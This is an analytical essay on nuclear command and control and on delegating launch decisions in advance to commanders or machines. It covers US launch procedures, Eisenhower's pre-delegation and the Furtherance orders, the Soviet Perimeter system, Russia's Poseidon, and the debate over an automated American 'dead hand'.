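# Delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems: incentives, speed and conventional threats to nuclear command

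## How nuclear weapons are commanded and what stability means

Nuclear command and control is the system a state uses to order, use or withhold its nuclear weapons. It consists of the people with authority over the weapons, the procedures they follow, the sensors that warn of an attack and the communications that carry orders to the forces. Computers have done part of this work since the 1960s. A state can go further by deciding in advance how its forces will respond to certain events, and leaving the response to a subordinate commander or a machine. The appeal is a faster and more certain response. A missile can cross from one continent to another in under thirty minutes, and an attack could kill a country's leaders, or cut their links to the forces, before they had given any order. But warning systems have given false alarms in the past, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

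Nine states have nuclear weapons, and their command systems differ a good deal. *NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, 2019), which reported on a workshop of fifty specialists, found that the national systems are technically dissimilar and share no common standard of performance. The United States had a vast stock of decades-old equipment, while China was fitting newer technology to a much simpler structure. The American system is the usual example because it is by far the best described in public, but its timings and safeguards are a poor guide to North Korea's.

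American doctrine distinguishes the authority to direct nuclear operations from the means of doing so. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* describes nuclear command and control (NC2) as the president's "exercise of authority and direction" over nuclear operations. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) covers the means: command posts, warning satellites, radars, radio links, staff and procedures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate of 250 separate systems. The distinction matters in wartime because a president can have the authority to give an order but no working line to anyone who could carry it out. Outside doctrine, "nuclear command and control" usually refers to both the authority and the means.

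### Five steps from alert to launch

If an opponent launched intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at the United States, the response would have five steps: detect the launch, assess whether it is an attack, decide what to do, transmit the order and execute it. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes the sequence in detail, based partly on interviews with a former head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is in charge of US nuclear forces.

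Detecting a missile launch takes very little human effort. Satellites with infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations process the data and send it to STRATCOM in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command in Colorado. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces the warning system from a line of fifty-seven Arctic radars, completed in 1957 to detect bombers, through the missile-warning radars of 1961 to the first warning satellites in the 1970s. SAGE, one of the earliest computer networks, entered service at about the same time as the Arctic line and connected the centres that controlled fighters and anti-aircraft missiles.

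People become involved at the assessment stage, when staff combine the sensor reports with available intelligence and automated displays show the result. Warning crews then hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the event on the display is real. They also look for agreement between two sources that work on different physical principles, such as an infrared satellite and a radar. In the Department of Defense's account, the final assessment rests partly on the sensor data and partly on the NORAD commander's judgment of whether the data are valid. Ground radars, the second source, would not detect the missiles until roughly ten minutes after launch, by Knight-Boyle's account, and a president under pressure could order a strike before they reported anything.

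The US president alone makes the decision, and computers have the smallest part in it. Military and civilian advisers join an emergency conference if they can be reached, but the president need not follow their advice or even ask for it. A military aide carries a book of strike options that planners prepared long beforehand and keep up to date. The president can choose one of them, wait for the warheads to land, or ask for something new, though planners could not build a large strike from scratch in the time available. Experts whom Knight-Boyle cites put that time at under ten minutes, and Ronald Reagan put it at six in his memoir. Russia's procedure, as Arceneaux (2023) describes it in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, requires the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together.

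Next the order has to reach the crews. The president reads out a code from a card to prove their identity, but this code doesn't unlock the weapons. The defense secretary may confirm that the order came from the president, or an officer in the command center may do so instead (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The center then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, which contains the strike plan, the launch time, and the codes that authenticate the order and unlock the weapons. All this takes about a minute.

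This step has long been automated. The Strategic Automated Command and Control System exists mainly to send and receive these messages, according to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2016). That report, *Information Technology* (2016), put the system's age at 53 years and found it running on a 1970s IBM computer with eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force has since moved it to solid-state storage, according to Insinna's *The US nuclear forces’ Dr. Strangelove-era messaging system*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that a person had to activate the American message system, which then automatically delivered the launch order to commanders in the field. The automation covers only delivery, and the president decides whether to issue the order.

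Crews carry out the launch order after comparing the codes in the message with codes from a locked safe. In the missile fields, they enter the number of the strike plan into a launch computer and turn their keys at the set time. ICBMs can launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while submarines need about fifteen. The computer mainly helps with aiming. In the early years of the Minuteman missile, technicians had to load new tapes by hand at each silo to change a target, according to the enthusiasts' page *Rapid Execution And Combat Targeting System*. An electronic system, the Command Data Buffer, ended that practice but still needed thirty or forty minutes for retargeting that its successor, REACT, does in a few, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*. REACT also connects incoming communications to the weapon controls,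 so that instructions pass between them electronically, but the crew keeps control of the launch keys.

An attacking missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive. Detecting it takes moments, sending the order to respond takes a minute, and firing the silo missiles takes two. People use most of the remaining time to work out whether the attack is real and what to do about it. Sixty years of automation have shortened nearly every other step, so a state that wants its land-based missiles to respond even faster has little left to cut except the time for human judgment.

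### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Cortino and Murphy list both as strict requirements of the American system. Arceneaux explains why the two conflict. If leaders let lower commanders use the weapons on their own judgment, an attack on the capital no longer prevents retaliation, but fewer people are in a position to stop a mistaken launch. Tight central control limits what a rogue or panicked officer can do, but an enemy who kills the leaders or cuts their communications may escape retaliation.

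The same trade-off appears in small engineering choices. According to Knight-Boyle, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of fifty American ICBMs, and a launch takes the votes of two crews. One crew that misreads a message therefore cannot fire the missiles alone. But the launch can still go ahead if an enemy destroys three of the five control centres, or if three crews refuse the order because they believe it is a mistake. Requiring four votes would make the squadron safer in peacetime but would make it easier for an enemy to prevent a launch in war.

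Warning crews face a similar trade-off. A STRATCOM instruction on missile warning, which the Nautilus Institute (2026) obtained and summarised, sets a doctrine for regional theatres of accepting possible false warnings in return for more time to raise the alert. Waiting for better evidence would reduce false alarms but leave less time for everyone who has to act on a real warning.

It is easier to test whether nuclear weapons will "always" launch when ordered than whether they will "never" launch without authorisation. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, describes another STRATCOM instruction that treats NC3 as testable and quantifies how reliably crews carry out their procedures. Crews can rehearse a launch repeatedly, but a record free of unauthorised launches shows only that none has happened so far.

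Better technology can ease this trade-off by making both demands easier to meet. According to Knight-Boyle, faster forces, better communications and better warning helped American presidents take back authority that commanders had held earlier in the Cold War. With the same equipment, though, an added safeguard usually adds either delay or another point at which a valid order can fail.

### Stability and how it fails

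A state has a secure second strike if it could absorb a nuclear first strike and still inflict damage the attacker would find unacceptable. A missile submarine provides this ability if it stays hidden at sea and can still receive an order after the capital is destroyed. Arceneaux observes that much of the writing on nuclear strategy assumes a secure second strike is easy to obtain, and that weak command systems undermine this assumption.

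Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear power feels pressed to strike first, even in a crisis. Two rivals that cannot find each other's submarines are stable in this sense, because neither would lose its ability to retaliate by waiting. Arceneaux defines the term more broadly, as the ability of states to get through a crisis without escalating to nuclear use. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* defines it by the absence of pressure to strike first, so war remains possible between stable rivals, but only if one of them deliberately chooses it. This narrower definition seems better for judging automation because it isolates the pressure that fear and haste create and excludes wars that a leader wants for other reasons.

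Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land. A president who ordered the silo missiles launched fifteen minutes into the alert described above would be launching on warning. American policy allows this but does not require it. The option matters most for these missiles, which cannot move and which a first strike might destroy. Knight-Boyle argues that it encourages a "use-it-or-lose-it" frame of mind. Launch on warning can substitute for a secure second strike, but only poorly, because retaliation then depends on the warning being right.

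Some escalation happens without anyone choosing it. It is accidental when nobody intended the act, as when a faulty component launches a missile. It is inadvertent when a state acts deliberately but unknowingly crosses an opponent's red line. For example, an air force might bomb a radar that it thinks is only part of the air defences, when the opponent also relies on it for nuclear warning. Specialists call this mixing of nuclear and conventional systems entanglement. Arceneaux adds unauthorised use, such as a commander firing without permission because enemy troops are about to overrun the unit. A launch ordered on a false alarm fits none of these definitions well, because the order would be deliberate but the attack it answered would not be real. This was the danger in 1983, when Soviet computers reported American missiles that were not there.

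### Written rules and learned patterns

Most automation in nuclear command is rule-based, meaning that it follows if/then statements that engineers wrote. For example, a system might raise an alert if a heat source exceeds a set brightness and lasts longer than a set number of seconds. A machine-learning system instead derives patterns from examples, labelled or unlabelled, and applies them to new cases, often with a confidence score. If a rule-based system raises a false alert, an engineer can in principle find the rule responsible and change it, but a machine-learning system may have no single rule to find. Its developers would also have to rely on simulated nuclear attacks to train it, because there is no large archive of real ones.

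Machine learning played no part in the 1983 false alarm or in Perimeter, the Soviet system for ensuring retaliation if the leadership had been killed or cut off. Delegating a launch to a machine therefore does not depend on recent advances in AI and would need only sensors, a timer and a radio link. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (September 2025), Lieutenant General Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but thought it almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems, such as intelligence and surveillance. STRATCOM's commander had told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI to speed up decision-making, with humans keeping the authority. Machine learning adds the ability to attempt work that written rules handle badly, above all weighing ambiguous evidence, which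 now takes up much of the half hour.

Three questions follow. Why would a government that has guarded its control over nuclear weapons so closely commit itself in advance to a response it might regret? What can conventional weapons, especially autonomous ones, do to the satellites, radars, command posts and communications on which that control depends? If conventional fighting becomes faster than people can decide, will nuclear rivals feel more pressure to strike first, or can they still take their time over nuclear decisions?

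## What it means to delegate a nuclear decision in advance

A leader delegates a nuclear decision in advance by deciding who or what may act if a certain event occurs. A strike plan becomes delegation when the leader adds a permission that takes effect later, perhaps after the leader's death. Without that permission, nobody may use the plan until the leader says so. The permission can go to a person or a machine. The best-documented cases by far involve American generals and admirals, and most of their difficulties had little to do with hardware.

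Such arrangements differ in four ways: who or what receives the authority, what condition triggers it, how much judgment remains once the condition arises, and whether recall is possible. People may have to judge whether the condition has really arisen, what to do about it, both, or neither. Recall can mean withdrawing the permission before anyone has used it, or stopping weapons already on their way, which is possible with bombers but not with ballistic missiles.

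Specialists use the term pre-delegation for giving a person below the head of government the authority to make a nuclear decision in advance. An automated launch system can launch without a further human decision once someone has switched it on. A dead hand system is meant to ensure retaliation when the leaders are dead or cut off. It can work through people, machines or both, and much of the confusion about the Soviet system comes from assuming that it must be fully automatic.

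### Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders

The American arrangements began with air defence. In April 1956 President Dwight Eisenhower approved the use of nuclear weapons, under specified conditions, against air attack on the United States, its territories and its coastal zones. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* summarises that decision. A wider authorisation followed in May 1957. According to the chronology in the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower's last step came in late 1959, when he approved instructions for the heads of the Strategic Air Command, which had the long-range bombers and missiles, and of the European and Atlantic commands. He wanted a rapid nuclear response to remain possible if a Soviet attack on Washington killed him.

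According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, a commander could use nuclear weapons under this advance authority only when events clearly left no time for a decision by the president or a successor. The commander had to make sure not to assume the authority through "accident or misinformation", and it lapsed as soon as anyone could reach the president.

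A commander's authority also depended on who was under attack. Commanders could fire at incoming bombers, or at submarines about to launch missiles, without consulting anyone. If Soviet forces attacked American troops overseas, the commander had to make every effort to reach the president, and could then strike the attacking forces but not the Soviet Union itself. Commanders could strike Soviet territory only if the United States was attacked, and in that case the head of the Strategic Air Command had instructions to order the strike if he could not reach the president. The National Security Archive reads these limits as an effort to prevent a clash, over Berlin for example, from automatically becoming a general nuclear war. But Burr (2001) points out that the overseas provisions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attack. If Warsaw Pact armies had overwhelmed American forces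 in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the European commander could have used nuclear weapons first.

Eisenhower saw the weakness of delegating the decision in advance. At a meeting in December 1958, recorded in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, he asked whether a commander would decide that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier. He said there was an "infinite variety" of possible conditions. His officials replied that the letter before him contained only principles and that each commander would get specific instructions later. Eisenhower took the letter away to study it. He kept tightening the wording for another year, and according to Burr he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the result.

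The condition for using the delegated authority caused more trouble than the wording. Eisenhower wanted a commander to know for a fact that a nuclear attack on the United States had happened, but a commander who has lost contact with Washington is badly placed to know this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* told the commander to try every available means of communication, and only after establishing that all of them had failed to "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States". Large parts of the text are still secret and may contain further safeguards, but the released part treats a loss of communication as evidence of an attack, when a broken cable could also cause it.

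Such silences were common. Daniel Ellsberg, then a defence analyst, reported that Pacific Command in Hawaii lost contact with Washington for part of almost every day. Its commander, Admiral Harry Felt, had passed his authority down to subordinates, whose own links to Hawaii also failed regularly. Eisenhower had worried about this kind of sub-delegation in 1958 and had wanted nobody to allow it without his specific approval. He had intended the permission for a handful of people after a catastrophe, but in the Pacific a larger number could use it during a routine loss of contact.

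Eisenhower's successors disliked the arrangement but kept it. In January 1961 the White House aide McGeorge Bundy warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate facing a substantial Russian attack could start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place, including during the Cuban missile crisis. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, said in January 1963 that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide. In March 1964 he nevertheless recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version of the instructions.

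By 1968 the orders, code-named "Furtherance", had become much more mechanical than Eisenhower's gradations suggest. If an attack killed the president, or nobody could find him, commanders were to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, notes that this applied even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and whichever country was responsible. In the National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968), Johnson's advisers recommend allowing a limited response against one country, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, said of the existing orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the changes the next day.

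Furtherance suggests that delegating a decision to a person does not guarantee human judgment. The commanders still had to judge whether the country was under attack and the president gone, but they had almost no say in what followed. A machine with the same orders would have sent the same weapons to the same two countries. It is not publicly known whether any pre-delegation survives in the United States. The *Los Angeles Times* article *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources in 1998 who said that some elements did.

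### Britain's letters and Pakistan's silence

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captains of the country's four missile submarines, and each captain keeps a copy in a safe on board. A captain may open this "letter of last resort" only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a designated deputy can give orders. The checks are secret, though by one well-known account they include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The letter may reportedly tell the captain to retaliate, to hold fire, to place the submarine under an ally's command, or to use his own judgment. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

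Unlike the Furtherance orders, the British letter can leave the captain the entire decision or none of it, and nobody outside can tell which. In both countries, the hardest judgment falls to someone who has lost contact with home and has to work out why. A British captain has more time, because he can wait for days in an undetected submarine before opening the safe. An American commander in 1960 expected to lose his bombers and missiles if he waited.

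Very little is certain about pre-delegation in Pakistan. Formal authority over its weapons belongs to the National Command Authority, a group of civilian and military leaders under the prime minister, and a military-run secretariat, the Strategic Plans Division, manages the arsenal. Pakistani officials say that control is centralised and that they have not pre-delegated it. Outside analysts have doubted whether control could stay centralised through a war with India, mainly because of the Nasr, a missile with a range of about sixty kilometres that Pakistan first tested in 2011. It is meant to stop Indian armoured columns, so its crews would have to be close to the fighting, where they might lose contact with headquarters or be overrun by Indian troops. The analysts' doubt is an inference from the missile's range, and no Pakistani order comparable to Eisenhower's has become public.

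### Perimeter, the Soviet dead hand

The Soviet Union faced the same problem as Eisenhower and relied more on machines to solve it. Development of its system, Perimeter, began in 1974, test flights ran from 1979, and its entry into service is usually dated to January 1985. The fullest account of its logic comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who helped build it and later described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* summarises the four steps, and other accounts add detail.

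The system was off in peacetime, and a senior official would switch it on in a crisis. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the procedure from interviews with Russian designers and operators. In its account, the General Staff, the highest military body, sent a coded message from its war room to a radio bunker about forty miles south of Moscow. The message contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, and the bunker could do nothing without it.

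Once switched on, Perimeter monitored seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one, it checked for a working link to the General Staff. If the link worked and a certain time (probably between fifteen minutes and an hour) passed without further signs of attack, the system shut down, on the assumption that people who could order retaliation were still there. If there was no working link, authority passed to the duty officers in a deep bunker, bypassing the layers of command above them.

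The officers would then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. The rockets would fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting launch orders directly to the nuclear missiles below, which could fire without any action by their crews. They were meant for the aftermath of a large attack, when cables and ground antennas might no longer work and many of the crews would be dead.

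This last part certainly worked in a test on 13 November 1984. Blair writes that the Soviet General Staff started an exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad, and a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a command rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket flew within radio range of the missile fields in Kazakhstan and relayed the order. An SS-18, one of the largest Soviet missiles, then left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked both missiles, which were fired forty minutes apart.

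#### What the Soviet officials disagreed about

The former officials who spoke after the Cold War contradict each other about what would trigger a launch. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), prepared for the Pentagon, collects many of their interviews. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been in charge of the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system "in place" that would launch every remaining missile, without anyone having to push a button, if it detected a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure. When the interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin answered that the system was not switched on and was only for a crisis.

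Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed the sensor trigger but that it had never come into being. Two senior officials had approved the concept, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev turned it down, evidently after becoming chief of the General Staff in September 1984. In Surikov's account, as Hines and colleagues record it, Korobushin persuaded Akhromeyev to reject it. General Andrian Danilevich, who had worked on doctrine at the General Staff, also said that the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous. Vitaly Katayev, a senior adviser on the Central Committee's staff, said that the Dead Hand had definitely been operational by the early 1980s, but that people would have activated it by hand.

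Most of this is consistent if different speakers used "Dead Hand" to mean different things. Rijmenants (2010), summarising Katayev's interview, describes the Dead Hand as one of two ways of triggering the command rockets. Surikov could then be right that the purely sensor-driven trigger never entered service, and Katayev could be right that the rockets did. A second-hand summary on Daily Kos (2009) gives a similar account. It says Soviet planners drew up a version without people, backed away from it, and instead put three or four duty officers in a buried bunker with a checklist. The officers had to check whether the switch was on, whether the lines to the leadership were dead, and whether there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes.

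Korobushin's account is the hardest to reconcile with the others. He may have been describing a design, exaggerating Soviet strength to an American, or telling the truth. The record of his interview comes from notes, and it switches between a system that "would" launch and one that "would have" launched. The 1984 test cannot settle the question, because it showed that a rocket could relay an order but not whether sensors or a person had produced it. The test's date doesn't help either, because it took place two months after Akhromeyev's promotion.

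The evidence seems to best fit a semi-automatic system. Yarynich, who worked on the system, and Pavel Podvig, a leading researcher on Russian nuclear forces, both support this view. In a 1993 article, Blair described almost all of the apparatus as automated, apart from a small team that carried out "certain mechanical procedures". The Independent reported that other specialists at the time thought his account unlikely but by no means impossible. Later he too described the retaliation as semi-automatic. But all of this rests on testimony, and no public Soviet technical document shows what the officers in the bunker could decide.

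Russian officials have since confirmed that Perimeter exists but have not clarified how it works. Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, said in 2011 that it was operational. In 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general and their former chief of staff, warned that it might become ineffective once the United States had left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles. Dmitry Medvedev, the former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in the summer of 2025, and Trump said he was moving two submarines in response. Yesin's warning is perhaps more informative than the other statements, because it did not improve Russia's reputation.

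#### Did it take pressure off Soviet leaders?

Yarynich argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. Without it, a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning of attack could launch at once and perhaps start a war over a false alarm, or wait and perhaps die before giving the order. With Perimeter on, the leader could wait, because retaliation would still follow a real attack. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and the system would stand down.

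The logic is sound as far as it goes, and it compares well with launch on warning, because nuclear explosions on one's own soil are much better evidence of an attack than dots on a radar screen. But it only works if the leader believes that the bunker and the rockets would survive, and has switched the system on in time. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* notes that a surprise strike would leave no opportunity to raise the readiness of the forces, and there would likewise be no opportunity to switch the system on. There is also a risk of launching by mistake, because while Perimeter is on, a single accidental explosion and a broken link to the General Staff would together satisfy its conditions. McNamara had almost exactly this worry in 1963, but about a commander rather than a bunker.

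There is also little sign that the Soviet military relaxed. Korobushin said that its main aim had been to launch as soon as it detected an American attack, and that all its force calculations assumed retaliation before the warheads landed. Perimeter may have comforted the people who designed it, and perhaps a leader who knew of it. The claim about how Soviet leaders would have behaved in a crisis has never been tested.

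The four questions bring out how little the cases have in common beyond their purpose:

| Arrangement | Recipient | Trigger | Judgment that remains | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eisenhower's instructions, 1959 | A few senior commanders | Major attack, with no time or no means to reach the president | Whether the attack is real; some choice of response | Lapses on contact with the president; bombers can turn back |
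| Furtherance orders, before October 1968 | Senior commanders | President dead or missing during an attack | Whether the condition holds; almost none over the response | President can rewrite the orders beforehand; bombers can turn back |
| British letters of last resort | Submarine captain | Captain concludes that the government is gone | Whether the condition holds; the letter fixes the rest or leaves it open | Prime minister can replace the letter; nobody can after a launch |
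| Pakistan | Officially nobody; unknown in war | Unknown; analysts suggest lost contact or the approach of enemy troops | Unknown | Unknown |
| Perimeter with duty officers | Officers in a bunker | System on, nuclear explosions, no link to the General Staff | Little over the condition; disputed over the launch | Contact with the General Staff blocks it; nobody can after a launch |
| Perimeter with the sensor trigger alone | Machine | Same as above | None | Same as above |

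### Cases that strain the definition

In the American form of launch on warning, the president still decides after the alert has begun, so the decision is not delegated in advance. It looks like delegation because the strike plan is ready beforehand. The prepared plan makes some choices easier than others, which matters a great deal in practice.

According to The Moscow Times, the Soviet leader could use the codes in his briefcase to order either an immediate strike or a conditional one, which would go ahead only after verification that missiles were on their way. The conditional order is a form of delegation, even if it lasts only a few minutes, because the leader makes the decision in advance and leaves someone else to find out whether its condition is true.

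Korobushin's timings suggest that Soviet leaders did not strictly need a conditional order against missiles from the American mainland. Satellites would detect a launch about thirty minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about fourteen minutes before. The order to launch took thirteen seconds to reach every launch site, and the missiles needed sixty seconds to get ready. In theory, this left nearly thirteen minutes for a decision after the radar confirmation. A missile from a submarine close to the coast would leave much less time, and a conditional order becomes more attractive as that time shrinks.

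Some officers only confirm what a machine has found. On an organisation chart such an officer is "in the loop", meaning that nothing happens without their approval, but they have real authority only if they can refuse for a reason that isn't on the checklist. The officers in the Perimeter bunker would have been deep underground, cut off from their superiors, with little to go on except the readings that had already satisfied the system. Their judgment could affect the outcome only if they were free to doubt the system's three indicator lights, rather than under orders to launch once all three were on, and even then they had few means of exercising it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that even people with real authority may surrender their judgment to an automated system in a crisis.

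An American missile crew, by contrast, confirms only that the president has decided to launch, and does not have to judge whether an attack is under way. However little discretion it has, a person has already made the decision. The leader who relied on the officers in the bunker had decided only what should happen if certain conditions were met, and the officers' confirmation was the last point at which a person could notice that they had not been met.

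Uncrewed vehicles raise another difficulty, because a machine can have a great deal of autonomy without any authority to start a nuclear war. An ordinary ballistic missile already steers itself, but an uncrewed vehicle may operate alone for much longer and may set out before anyone has decided to use its weapon. Horowitz and colleagues consider nuclear-armed drones that could patrol in this way for long periods. Such a drone could go out of control or be hacked, with no crew on board to notice that something was wrong. Horowitz and colleagues also note that a government whose ruler fears a coup might still want these drones, because a few trusted people could control the weapons without depending on the loyalty of pilots.

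The closest real example is Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead to an enemy coast. Vladimir Putin announced it in 2018 and reported a successful test in October 2025. The first submarine built to carry it, the Khabarovsk, began sea trials in August 2026, but The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) found no confirmation that Poseidon is a finished weapon. Putin had said in July only that Russia was working towards completing Poseidon and putting it on combat duty. By late October the head of a Russian naval support organisation was saying that the Khabarovsk would soon join the fleet, according to Sputnik's *俄社会组织：“波塞冬”潜航器载具“哈巴罗夫斯克”号核潜艇即将列装海军部队* (2026). Experts consulted by the newspaper *Izvestia* expect the first vehicles to go on duty before 2030, according to *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌*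 (2026).

One of those experts, Dmitry Boltenkov, said that Poseidon could wait motionless in the ocean and start its mission on receiving a signal. If so, people would still make the decision to attack, and the machine would handle only navigation and evading defences. But if the same vehicle were programmed to set off when a regular signal stopped arriving, it would be a dead hand system, and an opponent could not tell the difference by looking at it. The published accounts do not indicate that Russia plans this.

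The more immediate problem is recalling Poseidon after launch. El Cronista's *Russia moves forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* gives it a range of up to 10,000 kilometres and an operating depth of about a thousand metres. At the sixty to seventy knots that the Chinese article reports, a voyage of that length would take three to four days, and longer at a quieter speed. In that time, a war could end, or the two governments could discover that it had begun by mistake. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, so a message to stop might not reach a vehicle at that depth, and Russia has not said whether Poseidon could receive one.

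## The fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Governments have mostly delegated nuclear decisions in advance because they feared that an enemy could strike first and leave nobody able to strike back. Eisenhower had this fear when he approved his instructions in 1959, and so did the Soviet officers behind Perimeter. It leads to an argument for delegation that works for people as well as machines, though its recent supporters mostly have machines in mind. The argument has five premises:

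1. A nuclear first strike could kill a country's leaders or cut their links to the forces.
2. Warning of the strike would come too late for them to give a considered order.
3. A machine that already had its instructions would retaliate anyway.
4. An opponent who knew this would not strike.
5. The machine would add less risk of a wrongful launch than it would remove of an enemy attack.

If all five are true, the machine makes nuclear war less likely. Some of them are much easier to defend than others.

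In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin apply most of this argument to the United States. They show that a first strike could kill a president. Washington is a fixed target, and they point to cruise missiles that fly low, take winding routes and barely show up on radar. One Russian company has marketed a launcher for such missiles that looks like a shipping container. An enemy might fire these missiles before the main attack to knock out parts of the command system.

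Killing the president does not by itself prevent retaliation. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, pointed out that the United States always has missile submarines at sea. The United States also spread its leaders among fixed and mobile sites during the Cold War, when dozens of Soviet submarines could have fired at the capital. To prevent retaliation, an enemy would have to find the submarines or silence everyone who could send them an order. The danger of a strike on the leaders therefore depends on how many other people and communication links could take over. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that highly centralised command nodes in a network are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation.

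### How many minutes are left

The claim that warning would come too late rests partly on missile flight times. An intercontinental missile takes about thirty minutes to reach its target, and Lowther and McGiffin put the flight time of a submarine-launched missile at about fifteen.

India and Pakistan are much closer together. Without air resistance or the curve of the Earth, a ballistic missile on its lowest-energy path would take about √(2R/g) seconds, where R is the range in metres and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Islamabad and New Delhi are about 690 kilometres apart, which gives 375 seconds, or a little over six minutes. The motor takes time to build up speed, so seven minutes is a reasonable round figure.

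The remaining steps can use the American timings given earlier, including the wait for radar to confirm the attack. The time for conferring is an inference. If a president would have just under ten minutes to decide, about seven of the thirty minutes must go to warning conferences, reaching the president and explaining the options. For the two shorter flights, the table includes one minute for detection and no time for radar confirmation, on the assumption that the leader does not wait for it.

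| Minutes | Intercontinental missile | Submarine-launched missile | Islamabad to New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 | 7 |
| Detection and assessment by sensors | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Conference and briefing | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sending the order | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Launching land-based missiles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Left to decide | 10 | 4 | None (4 short) |

The last column applies American procedures to India and Pakistan, which have their own, so it is only a rough guide. But even if nobody conferred, a leader in either country would have only about three minutes. A government in that position can't sensibly plan to launch on warning, so it has to make its forces harder to destroy or let somebody else give the order.

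Lowther and McGiffin believe new weapons are pushing the United States in the same direction. They quote Rich Moore, an engineer at the research organisation RAND, who said a hypersonic cruise missile might take six minutes from launch to impact. They estimate that the president would have at most six minutes to decide.

O'Brien replies that the new Russian weapons change much less than this suggests. The Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gives leaders more time, although it hides its target for longer. Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo also on Lowther and McGiffin's list, would need days to cross an ocean and could not reach STRATCOM's headquarters in Nebraska. Stealthy cruise missiles are a real problem, but O'Brien notes that Washington has faced that problem for decades.

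Deciding faster would also do little about a missile that is hard to detect. Automating the decision helps only when the warning is too short for a president to decide but long enough for a computer to do so. People have time to decide if sensors detect the missile an hour away, and a machine has nothing to respond to if the sensors miss it altogether.

The deadline in the table also applies mainly to silo missiles, since a submarine can fire hours or days later. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies military innovation, told the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a state with a secure second strike can absorb some changes in speed "because you always have the ability to retaliate" (Field 2019, *Strangelove redux*).

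Lowther and McGiffin point out that a second strike means there has already been a first one. But launching sooner would not stop the warheads already on their way. It could save lives only by deterring the attack or by destroying enemy missiles still in their silos.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin hedged their proposal more than its title suggests. They wrote that the United States "may need to" develop an automated response system, and Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, later called the argument far more nuanced than the title. Under the proposal, the president would decide beforehand how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose the matching response from the approved options, and direct the forces to carry it out.

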